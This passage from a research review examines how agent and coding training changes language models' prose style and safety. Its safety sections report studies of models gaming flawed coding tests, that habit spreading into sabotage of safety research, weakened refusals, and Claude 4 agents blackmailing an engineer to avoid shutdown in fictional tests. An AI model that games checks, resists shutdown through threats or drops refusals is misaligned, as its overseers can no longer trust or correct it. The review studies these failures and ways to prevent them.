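| where this asymmetry bites | where this asymmetry causes a problem |
| verified red against the original | confirmed to fail on the original code |

Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its advice to developers. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that after many tool calls the model may write chains of arrows, give too much technical detail, or refer to reasoning that the user never saw. It suggests telling the model to drop the vocabulary it built up while working. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* lists "Prose runs long and dense" among the behaviours a developer may want to correct, and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has a section on making reports after long tasks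 easy to follow.

A model that uses shorthand at the end of a long job may be continuing in the style of its working notes, without any change in its conversational defaults. Dense answers in a fresh conversation without tools would be better evidence of a changed default.

### Counting the constructions that slow readers down

Clark and colleagues looked for such evidence in 14 models. Nine were recent (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5), and five were small open models (two versions of Llama 3.1 8B and three of Olmo 3 7B).

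In the chat setting, 12 of the 14 models discussed ten everyday topics, such as learning the guitar at 40, with a simulated user. They had no tools, and the conversations usually lasted 12 turns. The system prompt asked for a natural manner in a casual setting, so this wasn't a pure test of defaults, but if the instruction had any effect, it should have made the prose easier to read. In the coding setting, the nine recent models looked for bugs in five real code repositories. All 14 models also wrote essays for seven school assignments.

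The researchers analysed only the last message of each turn, which leaves out notes written between tool calls. They counted constructions that earlier research had linked to slower or more difficult reading:

| Construction | Example from a model | Why it can be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | The next word is hard to predict |
| Long dependency | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | The reader must remember "had" until "claims" |
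| Object relative without "that" | "the job you hate" | Nothing marks the start of the clause |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader expects a noun |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for people or animals | "the time objection misunderstands" | The subject can't literally do this |

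All of these are acceptable English, and "the job you hate" is clear. To test whether models use them more than people do, Clark and colleagues compared models' writing with film subtitles for chat, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for coding, and highly rated essays by American school students.

These matches are rough because film characters rarely explain how to choose a mortgage, and an adult would probably use more unusual word pairs than a 14-year-old. In a second comparison, a program therefore translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which should keep the meaning but make the wording more ordinary. If a construction becomes rarer after translation, the model had probably used it where a common alternative was available.

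Translation tends to make any text more ordinary, so even clear prose would probably change somewhat. For comparison, the word sequences of the two Llama models and Olmo's base model became only slightly more common after translation, if at all, while those of the recent models changed much more.

### What the linguists found

In the essays, all nine recent models used rare word sequences more often than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs meant for people or animals. The essays were the only setting with human scores for either measure. In conversation, most of the nine also put more distance between grammatically linked words, stacked more nouns together, and used more object relatives without "that" (as in "the book I read").

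The comparison with translations gave similar results. Across chat, coding and essays, nearly all the recent models overused rare word pairs, and most overused nouns as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that". They used object relative clauses with "that" less often than the translations did, which suggests that they were omitting the optional "that", not just writing more relative clauses.

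The differences were smaller in essays than in chat or coding. Clark and colleagues speculate that long exchanges encourage compression. But the chats involved no tools or earlier agent work, so shorthand picked up during a job can't explain the dense constructions in them.

The best clue about training comes from Olmo, where the overuse of rare word sequences grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model, and again to the reasoning model. The reasoning model looked much like the frontier models. Post-training doesn't always produce the style, though, since Llama 3.1 Instruct changed little under translation.

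This evidence points towards reasoning training, but it doesn't come from a controlled test. Olmo's instruction-tuned and reasoning models differ in more than one step of training, and a technical fault gave the reasoning model a different system prompt. None of the small models took part in the coding sessions, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of agent training specifically.

The study also measures constructions linked to reading difficulty, without testing any reader's comprehension. A programmer might understand "verified red" faster than the longer version, while someone asking about a dog would not understand it. Each model had only ten chats and five coding sessions, all in English.

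### How a length penalty changes grammar

Clark and colleagues propose that explanations become denser because a model trained on checked answers is rewarded whether or not anyone could follow its explanation. Human language, by contrast, has to work for listeners with limited memory, who stop following when a sentence gets too dense. If training also penalizes longer text, compressing the explanation increases the model's reward.

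They tested part of this idea on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. Its task was to turn a structured description of an event into one English sentence. If a man posts a book to some children, it could write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids". Both are correct, but the first is one token shorter. The reward was

$$R = c f - \lambda\,|y|$$

where $c$ is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format, $|y|$ is its length in tokens, and $\lambda$ is the cost of each token.

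Suppose GRPO samples 16 correct sentences, half of them seven tokens long and half eight. Without a length penalty, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ per token, the rewards are 0.93 and 0.92, so the short sentences get an advantage of +0.005 and the long ones −0.005.

That pressure is weak only because Clark and colleagues omitted standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation here is also 0.005, so dividing by it would turn the advantages into +1 and −1. A tiny penalty can therefore have a large effect on tasks the model has already mastered, where attempts differ only in length. Developers who filter out mastered tasks would avoid some of this pressure.

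The KL penalty pulls the other way, towards the original model. When two sentences earn the same task reward and differ by $\Delta$ tokens, the best balance between the two penalties is

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{short})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{long})} + \frac{\lambda\Delta}{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\pi^*$ is the ideal trained model and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. The experiments used a $\beta$ of 0.04. If the original model chose the short version half the time and the difference was one token, the formula gives 56% for $\lambda = 0.01$, 68% for 0.03 and 92% for 0.1. With no KL penalty there is no such balance, and the shift continues for as long as training does.

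Clark and colleagues found this pattern in 24 training runs, which covered four levels of length penalty, with and without the KL penalty, and three random seeds for each combination. Without the KL penalty, any length penalty made the model drop "that" over 98% of the time in the two trained constructions where it was optional. With the KL penalty, the preference for short versions grew more gradually. People, by contrast, are more likely to keep an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict, which is when it helps most.

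A style that doesn't affect the reward can evidently drift a long way by chance during RL, at least in a small model on a narrow task. In the runs with neither penalty, short and long versions earned the same reward, yet the model's final preference for the short version ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the seed. This result complicates the idea that RL leaves neutral habits alone, which Reflection reported for Beam.

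### How far the preference for short forms spread

The researchers then tested constructions that were not a target of the training:

| Construction | Short version | Long version | Did the length penalty increase the short version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sure (that)* | sure the door was locked | sure that the door was locked | Yes |
| *so (that)* | so we could follow along | so that we could follow along | Yes |
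| Possessive | the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | Only without the KL penalty |
| Passive | a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | No |
| Purpose clause | to catch the train | in order to catch the train | No |
| *all (of)* | all the cookies | all of the cookies | No clear test, as the original model nearly always used the short version |

The first two are similar to the training examples, because they also involve an optional "that". The other four are less similar, and only one of them shifted. So the model learned something broader than the sentences it was trained on, but much narrower than a general tendency towards brevity. With a KL penalty, none of the other four shifted.

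The trained models also answered 40 open-ended prompts unrelated to the task. This part of the experiment most resembles an unrelated chat turn, but Clark and colleagues plot the word statistics without drawing a conclusion from them.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar without any instruction to write densely. It doesn't establish that this happened to Claude or GPT, because the model had 1.5 billion parameters, the task was artificial, every answer was a single sentence, and there was no agent training.

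Real agent training does sometimes penalize length, though. Reflection did this when it trained Beam, and the model's final answers became much more predictable to the model itself. They may not have become easier for people to read, since a private shorthand would also be highly predictable to its author but baffling to everyone else.

### Explanations other than a length penalty

Saving tokens explains dropped words and stacked nouns well, but it explains the metaphors poorly. Anthropic's instruction against "mannered prose" (metaphor and flourish in place of direct statement) gives the example "this point earns its keep", which is longer than the plain "this point still matters". Fable 5.1's prose is also long as well as dense, which it shouldn't be if the only pressure were to save tokens.

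Models may also learn to write for themselves and for other agents. Anthropic says Fable 5 hands work to subagents, which are other copies or models that each do part of a job, more readily than earlier models did. Another model can attend to everything in its context at once, so it has little trouble connecting distant parts of a text, and it may know what the labels mean. Anthropic's account of vocabulary built up during long tasks fits this explanation.

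However, the habit would explain dense prose in ordinary chat only if it also spread from agent work. Researchers could test for this by asking checkpoints from before and after agent training the same everyday question, once in a new conversation and once after 50 tool calls. If only the later checkpoint wrote densely in the new conversation, that would suggest training had changed the default. If both wrote densely only after the tool calls, the cause would be the context.

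Preference tuning could explain at least the metaphors. A rater comparing two answers may choose the livelier one, and only a regular user notices that every answer is lively in the same way. OpenAI's reward for playful language similarly encouraged mentions of goblins. The blogger cmart (2026) considers this explanation in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* but doubts it because centuries of competition for readers never pushed human writing towards Claude's style. That argument seems weak to the extent that raters judge single answers rather than choosing what to read for years.

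A better reason for doubt is that preference tuning is much older than the complaint. Llama 3.1 Instruct was also preference-tuned but showed little of the pattern. Clark and colleagues also point out that human feedback has tended to reward longer answers, which makes it an unlikely source of compression. Different parts of Claudish may have different causes.

The style could also pass from one model to another. According to cmart, even models trained lightly on Claude's outputs, such as Kimi K3, sound like Claude. If so, a model could acquire the style through SFT without being trained with a length penalty or on agent tasks. Comparing model families would then be a poor way to identify the original cause.

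### The admission about GPT-5.2

Sam Altman's remarks on GPT-5.2's "unwieldy" prose remain the clearest public explanation from a developer of why a model's writing got worse, and they support neglect more than interference as the cause. He said OpenAI had "screwed that up", had "limited bandwidth", and had put coding and reasoning first. He hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5, which users had found easier to read.

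The two launches fit his account. As Search Engine Journal notes, OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. Its announcement of GPT-5.2 put spreadsheets, presentations, tools and code first, and mentioned writing only briefly.

Wilkins asks in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* whether improving models in one domain will start to make them worse in others. Altman's answer implies that it needn't, because the problem was a shortage of staff effort and attention. But if few people are checking the prose, coding work could damage it without anyone noticing before release, and OpenAI has published no comparison of GPT-5.2 checkpoints that could distinguish such damage from simple neglect. It's also unclear whether the "unwieldy" prose had the same features that the linguists later counted in other models.

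### Plainer prose in Claude Opus 5.5

Agent skill doesn't seem to require dense prose, since Anthropic's recent releases haven't become harder to read as they became better agents. Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, with Opus 5 on seven measures of reading difficulty in three settings. Opus 5.5 scored lower on 19 of the 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap.

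Opus 5.5 is also the stronger agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it a major step up from Opus 5 and describes a tester who used it to complete a 680,000-line code migration in under a day. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens to finish a task. Most tokens in agent work probably go to reasoning and tool calls, so a developer can save many tokens there without compressing the sentences that people read.

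A separate study by a marketing agency agrees on the direction. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) compares articles by ten models with human articles on nearly 10,000 matching topics:

| Model | Difference from human word use | Mannered-prose score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Human articles | – | 6.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 16.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 10.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.101 | not given |
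| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | 7.91 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote less mannered prose than Opus 5.5, but its overall word choice was further from human writing than that of Opus 5.5 or Astra's own predecessor. A single score for "human-like" style would hide this difference. The mannered-prose score comes from a model judge, Claude Opus 5, whose own articles were among those it rated.

Readers' opinions are mixed too. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* found Opus 5's responses "clearer and more concise" than the previous model's, although Opus 5 later scored worse than its successor on nearly every measure of difficulty. Anthropic chose the testimonial for its own launch, but the customer may well have been right. The comparison was with an older model, and specialists who use an agent for analysis may like a style that other people dislike.

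Neither study shows what Anthropic changed. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Graphite's Gregory Druck suspects developers test for well-known habits and try to remove them. The changes are consistent with his guess. Em dashes, the best-known habit, fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words to 0.015, far below the human rate. But the number of words, phrases and patterns that the model used at least twice as often as people do fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548, and some new ones appeared. Opus 5.5 wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5.

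## Whether safety and character cross between agent work and chat

A model's style can change while it remains just as honest, cautious and willing to refuse. To test these broader dispositions, some experiments start with agent or coding tasks and look for changes elsewhere, while others start with chat and look for effects on agents.

### When cheating on code spreads

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, after fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* recounts that those models also lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although their training data contained only code.

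In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the problem can also begin with RL. They trained models on coding tasks whose automatic checks had loopholes. Models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. *Conditional misalignment* reports that RLHF on chat-like prompts then removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on agent tests. Learning to cheat on code had therefore affected chat too, and a developer who tested only conversation after RLHF would have missed the misbehaviour that remained in agent work.

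In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the first part with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it with RL on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at the loopholes, which probably made cheating more common than in ordinary training. Misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to cheat, at about the time the cheating began. Models trained on a version without loopholes were also less misaligned than the models that cheated. This suggests that the cheating caused the misalignment and that coding practice alone did not.

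The misalignment score averages ten measures. Eight come from an automated auditor that questions the model over several turns, and two come from agent scenarios, such as one in which the model could frame a colleague. The score therefore doesn't measure ordinary conversation alone.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent the spread by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. A prompt that permitted cheating during RL did prevent the spread. What a model says about a behaviour in chat can be a poor guide to how later training will change the model.

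Models can also learn to cheat before RL starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found that cheating in as little as 1% of the SFT examples was enough to make the behavior resurface during RL, and that RL then spread it to other kinds of tasks. A few bad transcripts at the start of agent training could therefore have a lasting effect.

A model can learn the task without developing the wider misbehaviour. In SFT experiments on insecure code, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that models master the task before they become misaligned. A lower learning rate removed 76.5% of GPT-4o's misalignment and kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

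Cheating learned in agent work doesn't always spread far, either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on agentic coding tasks that rewarded cheating. After training, the model cheated far more often on one set of new coding problems, but only slightly more on single-turn writing tasks, which are closer to chat.

### Refusals after harmless agent training

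Agent training could weaken refusals even if nothing in it rewards bad behaviour, because nearly every example shows a model carrying out a request. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models on harmless web or coding tasks, then asked them to do harmful ones:

| Model and test | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
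| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

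Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but part of that increase comes from greater skill. Qwen's web results show this most clearly. After training, it refused eight of 63 harmful tasks, up from two, yet completed 36, up from nine. Refusals are better evidence of a changed disposition. They fell sharply in four of the eight cases and slightly in two, but rose in the other two.

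Fine-tuning may have changed how the models begin a reply more than their ability to detect harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, all of Llama's refusals on the web test began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model strongly favoured opening words that start the task, but a simple classifier applied to its internal states still responded to explicitly harmful words in the request.

If so, the model might still refuse in chat, where its replies begin differently. Hahm and colleagues tested only agent tasks. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) comes somewhat closer to chat by testing fine-tuned models on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on ToolACE, an ordinary tool-use dataset, lowered scores about as much as fine-tuning on data designed to contain harmful actions, with no loss of general knowledge. The similar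 drops may be due more to fine-tuning in general than to training on agent data, and none of the benchmarks measures refusals directly.

### Safety training that survived

Safety can survive later training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied legitimate requests that an agent could carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't say by how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and wrote it into the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

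Plaut used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of attempts at the same task. It makes the preferred attempt more probable and the rejected one less so, relative to a reference copy of the model, and needs no separate reward model. The experiment had four steps:

1. Various models attempted 144 tasks with simulated tools, producing 3,888 transcripts.
2. Two judge models scored each transcript from 0 to 3 for safety, and separately for helpfulness.
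3. For each kind of training, Plaut kept pairs of attempts whose scores differed by at least 2.
4. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters trained on half the tasks. Plaut tested them on the other half, using the judge that had not supplied their training scores.

Some models trained on safety first and helpfulness second. To measure how much of the first stage survived, Plaut compared their safety scores, $S$, with those of models that had only one kind of training:

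$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

Plaut found that when helpfulness training followed safety training, an average of 84% of the safety gain persisted. For example, if helpfulness training alone gave a safety score of 1.0 and safety training alone gave 2.5, a model trained for safety and then helpfulness would score 2.26, keeping 1.26 of the 1.5-point gain. When safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the earlier gain in helpfulness survived.

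Across all the training combinations, changes in helpfulness and safety were negatively correlated, and a linear fit accounted for 77% of the variation in safety changes ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on the average of the two scores didn't avoid this trade-off, although some transcripts in the data scored well on both. An agent can score well on both by looking up missing information before it acts.

These results don't contradict those of Hahm and colleagues, because refusing was rarely the right response to Plaut's tasks. The helpfulness training may also have been too weak to undo much, a possibility Plaut doesn't rule out. Every task used tools, so high persistence among agents doesn't show that safe behaviour in chat would survive agent training.

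### Which data erodes a value

A study of compassion for animals tested whether the subject of later training matters. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, started from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had trained on about 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals. They gave one copy SFT on general requests, such as brainstorming and answering questions, and another copy SFT on programming exercises, with the same settings. A judge model then scored answers to moral questions in English:

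| Later training | Compassion for animals | General moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| General helpfulness | 35.7% | 46.4% |
| Coding | 65.2% | 71.9% |

Training on general helpfulness data eroded the value, while the small rise after training on code could easily be chance. Seawell and colleagues attribute the difference to helpfulness data having more in common with moral questions than code does, which makes it more likely to change the same internal features. Answer length might also contribute. The general dataset, Dolly, consists largely of short answers written by people, and a model that learns to answer briefly has less room to mention an animal's welfare.

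The results after RL are less favourable to coding. On a set of questions in several languages, the model scored 30.3% after GRPO on coding and 15.4% after GRPO on general requests. Before either run, it would have scored about 44%, judging by its separate results in English and other languages. Coding therefore weakened the value less than general requests did, but still weakened it. The two runs also used different reward models, so the subject of the data may not explain the whole gap between them.

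The programming exercises involved no tools or long tasks, so none of this was agent training. If the pattern holds for agent work, a further round of chat training could change a model's values in conversation more than agent training does. That is another reason to be careful about using chat data for a control run.

### From chat to agent work

*Open Character Training* (2025) describes a public method for giving a model a persona, such as sarcastic, poetic or loving, by training it on synthetic conversations and reflections on its own character. A later experiment tested ten of these personas in three small models, using an agent scaffold, a program that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. The models had to complete a task and send an email. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the text.

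On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.86 to 0.94 in chat and 0.29 to 0.55 on the agents' emails. Guessing would score 0.09, so the personas had carried over to the emails, but much more weakly.

The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it could have missed a persona that was present in an email. To check, the experimenter removed the agent instructions and asked the models only to draft the email. Most of the drop came from the scaffold and a smaller part from the email format. Because personas such as sarcasm are largely a matter of tone, this is one of the few tests of whether conversational manner carries over between the two settings. But it tests transfer from chat to agent work, and transfer in the other direction might differ.

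Khursheed and colleagues found a similar gap with rules of conduct. They trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included a rule against gaming evaluations. The model then cheated less on single-turn writing tasks, but about as often as before on realistic software problems. Later RL that rewarded cheating taught it to cheat on code despite the rule, but it still cheated less on the writing tasks than a model that had the same RL without the constitution.

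In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of chat without tools. They attribute the blackmail to this gap in coverage, not to damage from training on other skills, partly because alignment kept improving during later RL. But that RL used tasks chosen to make the model less harmful, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effects of ordinary coding or agent tasks.

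Chat training could still fix much of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant has no tools and isn't in the dilemma itself. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on this data cut its misbehaviour in the agent scenarios from 22% to nearly zero. Training on scenarios that resembled the test took about 28 times as much data to achieve the same improvement.

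The result depended on the quality of the advice. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues think the data worked because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. In another Anthropic experiment, a model was first trained on documents about its intended values. Training it on simple single-turn conversations then improved its behaviour in complex agent tasks.

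OpenAI has the best-controlled evidence that good behaviour can carry over from chat to agent work. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) compared two models with the same amount of RL. For one model, they replaced 5% of the usual training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was also less deceptive when using tools, although the added conversations had not trained that directly.

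In a stricter test, the added conversations covered only health. The share of impossible coding problems on which the model avoided cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The model still cheated on most of these problems, but a few conversations about health evidently affected how it wrote code.

### One character or several

These results have two main possible explanations. A model might have one underlying character, so that training in any setting changes its behaviour everywhere, or it might have separate ways of behaving in different contexts, so that training changes its behaviour only in contexts similar to the training.

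A shared character best explains why conversations about health reduced cheating on code, why advice to users made agents less likely to blackmail anyone, and why models that cheated on code misbehaved in chat-like tests. However, the shared part may be modest. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models on many alignment tests, a model's rank on one test barely predicted its rank on another. The average correlation was about 0.11, which is more than chance would produce but far less than if one trait determined everything. Values can also change fairly independently of each other. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found that the synthetic texts about animals did not significantly change power-seeking or willingness to accept correction.

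Learning by context better explains the personas that faded inside an agent scaffold and the misbehaviour that survived chat-based repair. It also fits experiments that involve no training. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Each model's weights were the same in both settings, so the difference must come from the context. Part of the effect may come from wording, though, because the second version of each request mentioned the tools.

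Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models and found that a pattern of activity associated with refusing was weaker in four of the five when tools were present. Restoring it to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) suggests that models also refuse less with tools because a harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Some refusals returned when models that handle images were shown the original request and picture again before they answered.

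These comparisons also show that a safety difference between an agent and a chatbot need not come from agent training. Neither Hahm and colleagues nor Plaut tested the trained models in ordinary chat, so agent training may or may not explain their findings.

Both explanations can be partly right. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, 20% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. The 20% suggests a general shift, and the increase to 65% suggests a further effect of context. The Anthropic repair is also consistent with both explanations. If at most 70% of the misbehaviour remained on agent tests, a repair that used only chat had removed at least 30% of it.

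How much crosses over depends partly on what else is in the training data. In one experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. It then gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of plain questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template. Developers usually include chat in post-training, so a bad habit learned during agent work may be more likely to stay hidden in ordinary conversation than to show up there.

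## Training one model on both without damage

Developers can protect a model's chat behavior during agent training by changing the data, the weight updates or the number of models they train. These methods increasingly separate chat training from agent training, from mixing chat examples into the agent data to training two models and combining them afterwards. Much of the evidence comes from studies of math and chat rather than agent work, and these usually measure overall answer quality, not length or tone.

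### Mixing and ordering the data

Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math and general chat. A checker scored the math and a reward model scored the chat. The models trained on one subject after the other, or on both in every batch:

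| Training | Qwen, math | Qwen, chat | Llama, math | Llama, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 | 36.0 | −0.1 |
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Both mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 23.4 |

The chat score averages three benchmarks and can be negative because one of them runs from −100 to 100. Math training after chat training lowered Qwen's chat score by 7 points and erased all of Llama's chat gains.

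Putting math first caused a different problem for Qwen. Its chat score ended almost 10 points below that of the chat-only model. Cai and colleagues link this to math training, which usually made the model's outputs less varied and so left later chat training fewer alternatives to choose between. Agent training could have a similar effect, since Beam's final answers became much more predictable during its agent RL.

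Neither order was best for both models. Qwen did slightly better overall with chat training first, and Llama did much better with it last. The amount of training also mattered. Qwen's chat score ended at 47.2 when its chat training was doubled before the same round of math, but at 40.3 when the math training was doubled too.

Some other training runs lost far less. *CARE-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following, then chat, then math, and the math stage lowered the chat score only from 43.4 to 42.1. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's agentic teacher spent about a quarter of its RL run on only math, science and competitive programming, and then an eighth on only software engineering. Scores on the benchmarks Reflection tracked for the omitted subjects held steady, but none of those benchmarks covered chat.

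The best training order seems to depend on the subjects. *When Domains Interact* (2026) finds that training on math before science consistently works better than the reverse, but this is little help in deciding where to put agent work. Putting chat last, as Amazon did with Rufus-Air, at least means that no later stage can damage it.

Mixing math and chat training avoids having to choose an order, but it didn't prevent interference. Qwen's chat score was about as low with mixed training as when it trained on math first. Changing the proportions didn't solve the problem either. A model trained on 90% math and 10% chat still did worse at math than one trained on math alone.

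Developers may want to mix in general data even if they care only about agent work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on agent data alone made a model's interactions less reliable. Adding general instruction data improved its agent performance, apparently because agents also need to reason step by step and follow exact constraints.

### Replaying chat data

Replay means including examples of an older skill in later training. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes two sources for these examples. Jupiter-N's developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with public post-training data, and reused some of that data. They also had Nemotron 3 Super answer chat prompts and trained Jupiter-N on the answers. The second method works even when the original data isn't public, and developers can choose prompts for the skills they want to keep.

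In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, replay, which here meant mixing chat data into the training, prevented most of the loss in instruction following. Training Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, from 85% to 45%. When chat data made up 30% of the training mixture, IFEval fell only to 79%, but the document score reached only 36%. The training used documents rather than agent tasks, and IFEval doesn't measure conversational defaults.

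The right amount of replay can change during training. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, trained vision-language models on math while replaying general data. Their method, RECAP, keeps adjusting the weight of each training objective. For objective $k$, it calculates

$$s_k = c_k + i_k, \qquad \lambda_k = \frac{K e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $c_k$ is the recent improvement in the loss (the earlier average divided by the current one), $i_k$ measures how much the loss fluctuates, $K$ is the number of objectives and $T$ controls how strongly the weights differ. An objective that has stopped improving and is stable gets a lower weight $\lambda_k$.

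Suppose a formatting objective has levelled off, with $c = 1$ and $i = 0$, while a chat objective has $c = 1.2$ and $i = 0.3$. At the default $T$ of 5, their weights are 0.95 and 1.05. This adjustment is small, so most of the protection may come from simply including the general data. In one experiment, training on math alone lowered performance on a visual perception task by 7%, while RECAP raised it by 2%. Replay also shortened the model's reasoning, so data added to protect one ability can change a model's style on other tasks.

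Replay trains the model on the style of the saved answers as well as their content. If those answers are friendly and brief, replay should help keep the model friendly and brief, but it will also preserve any verbal tics they contain, as OpenAI found with its models' habit of mentioning goblins.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from a reference copy, but only on the text where the developer measures the divergence. Phan and colleagues point out that the usual penalty covers the current task, so it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. If every batch contains only shell sessions, the penalty keeps the model's behaviour in shell sessions close to the original. It protects conversational answers only to the extent that they depend on the same weights as the shell sessions.

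The penalty may be more useful when chat is part of the mixture. Lin and colleagues added a small KL penalty to RL on math, code, instruction following and chat. The chat score rose from 0.690 to 0.727 for a 30-billion-parameter model and from 0.628 to 0.680 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Math scores fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

These were the best chat scores of any method they tried, but the scores don't show that the models' conversational defaults stayed the same. The larger model scored only 0.639 before RL, so its chat had improved by the benchmarks' standards, and the length or tone of its replies may also have changed. To preserve existing defaults, a developer could measure the penalty on ordinary chat prompts while rewarding only the agent tasks, much as Zhao and colleagues did to contain trained habits.

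### Removing conflicts between gradients

Gradient surgery leaves the data alone and changes the update. In a mixed batch, the training program calculates separate gradients for chat and agent work. If their dot product is negative, the program removes the conflicting part of the agent gradient:

$$g_{agent}' = g_{agent} - \frac{g_{agent}\cdot g_{chat}}{\|g_{chat}\|^2}\, g_{chat}$$

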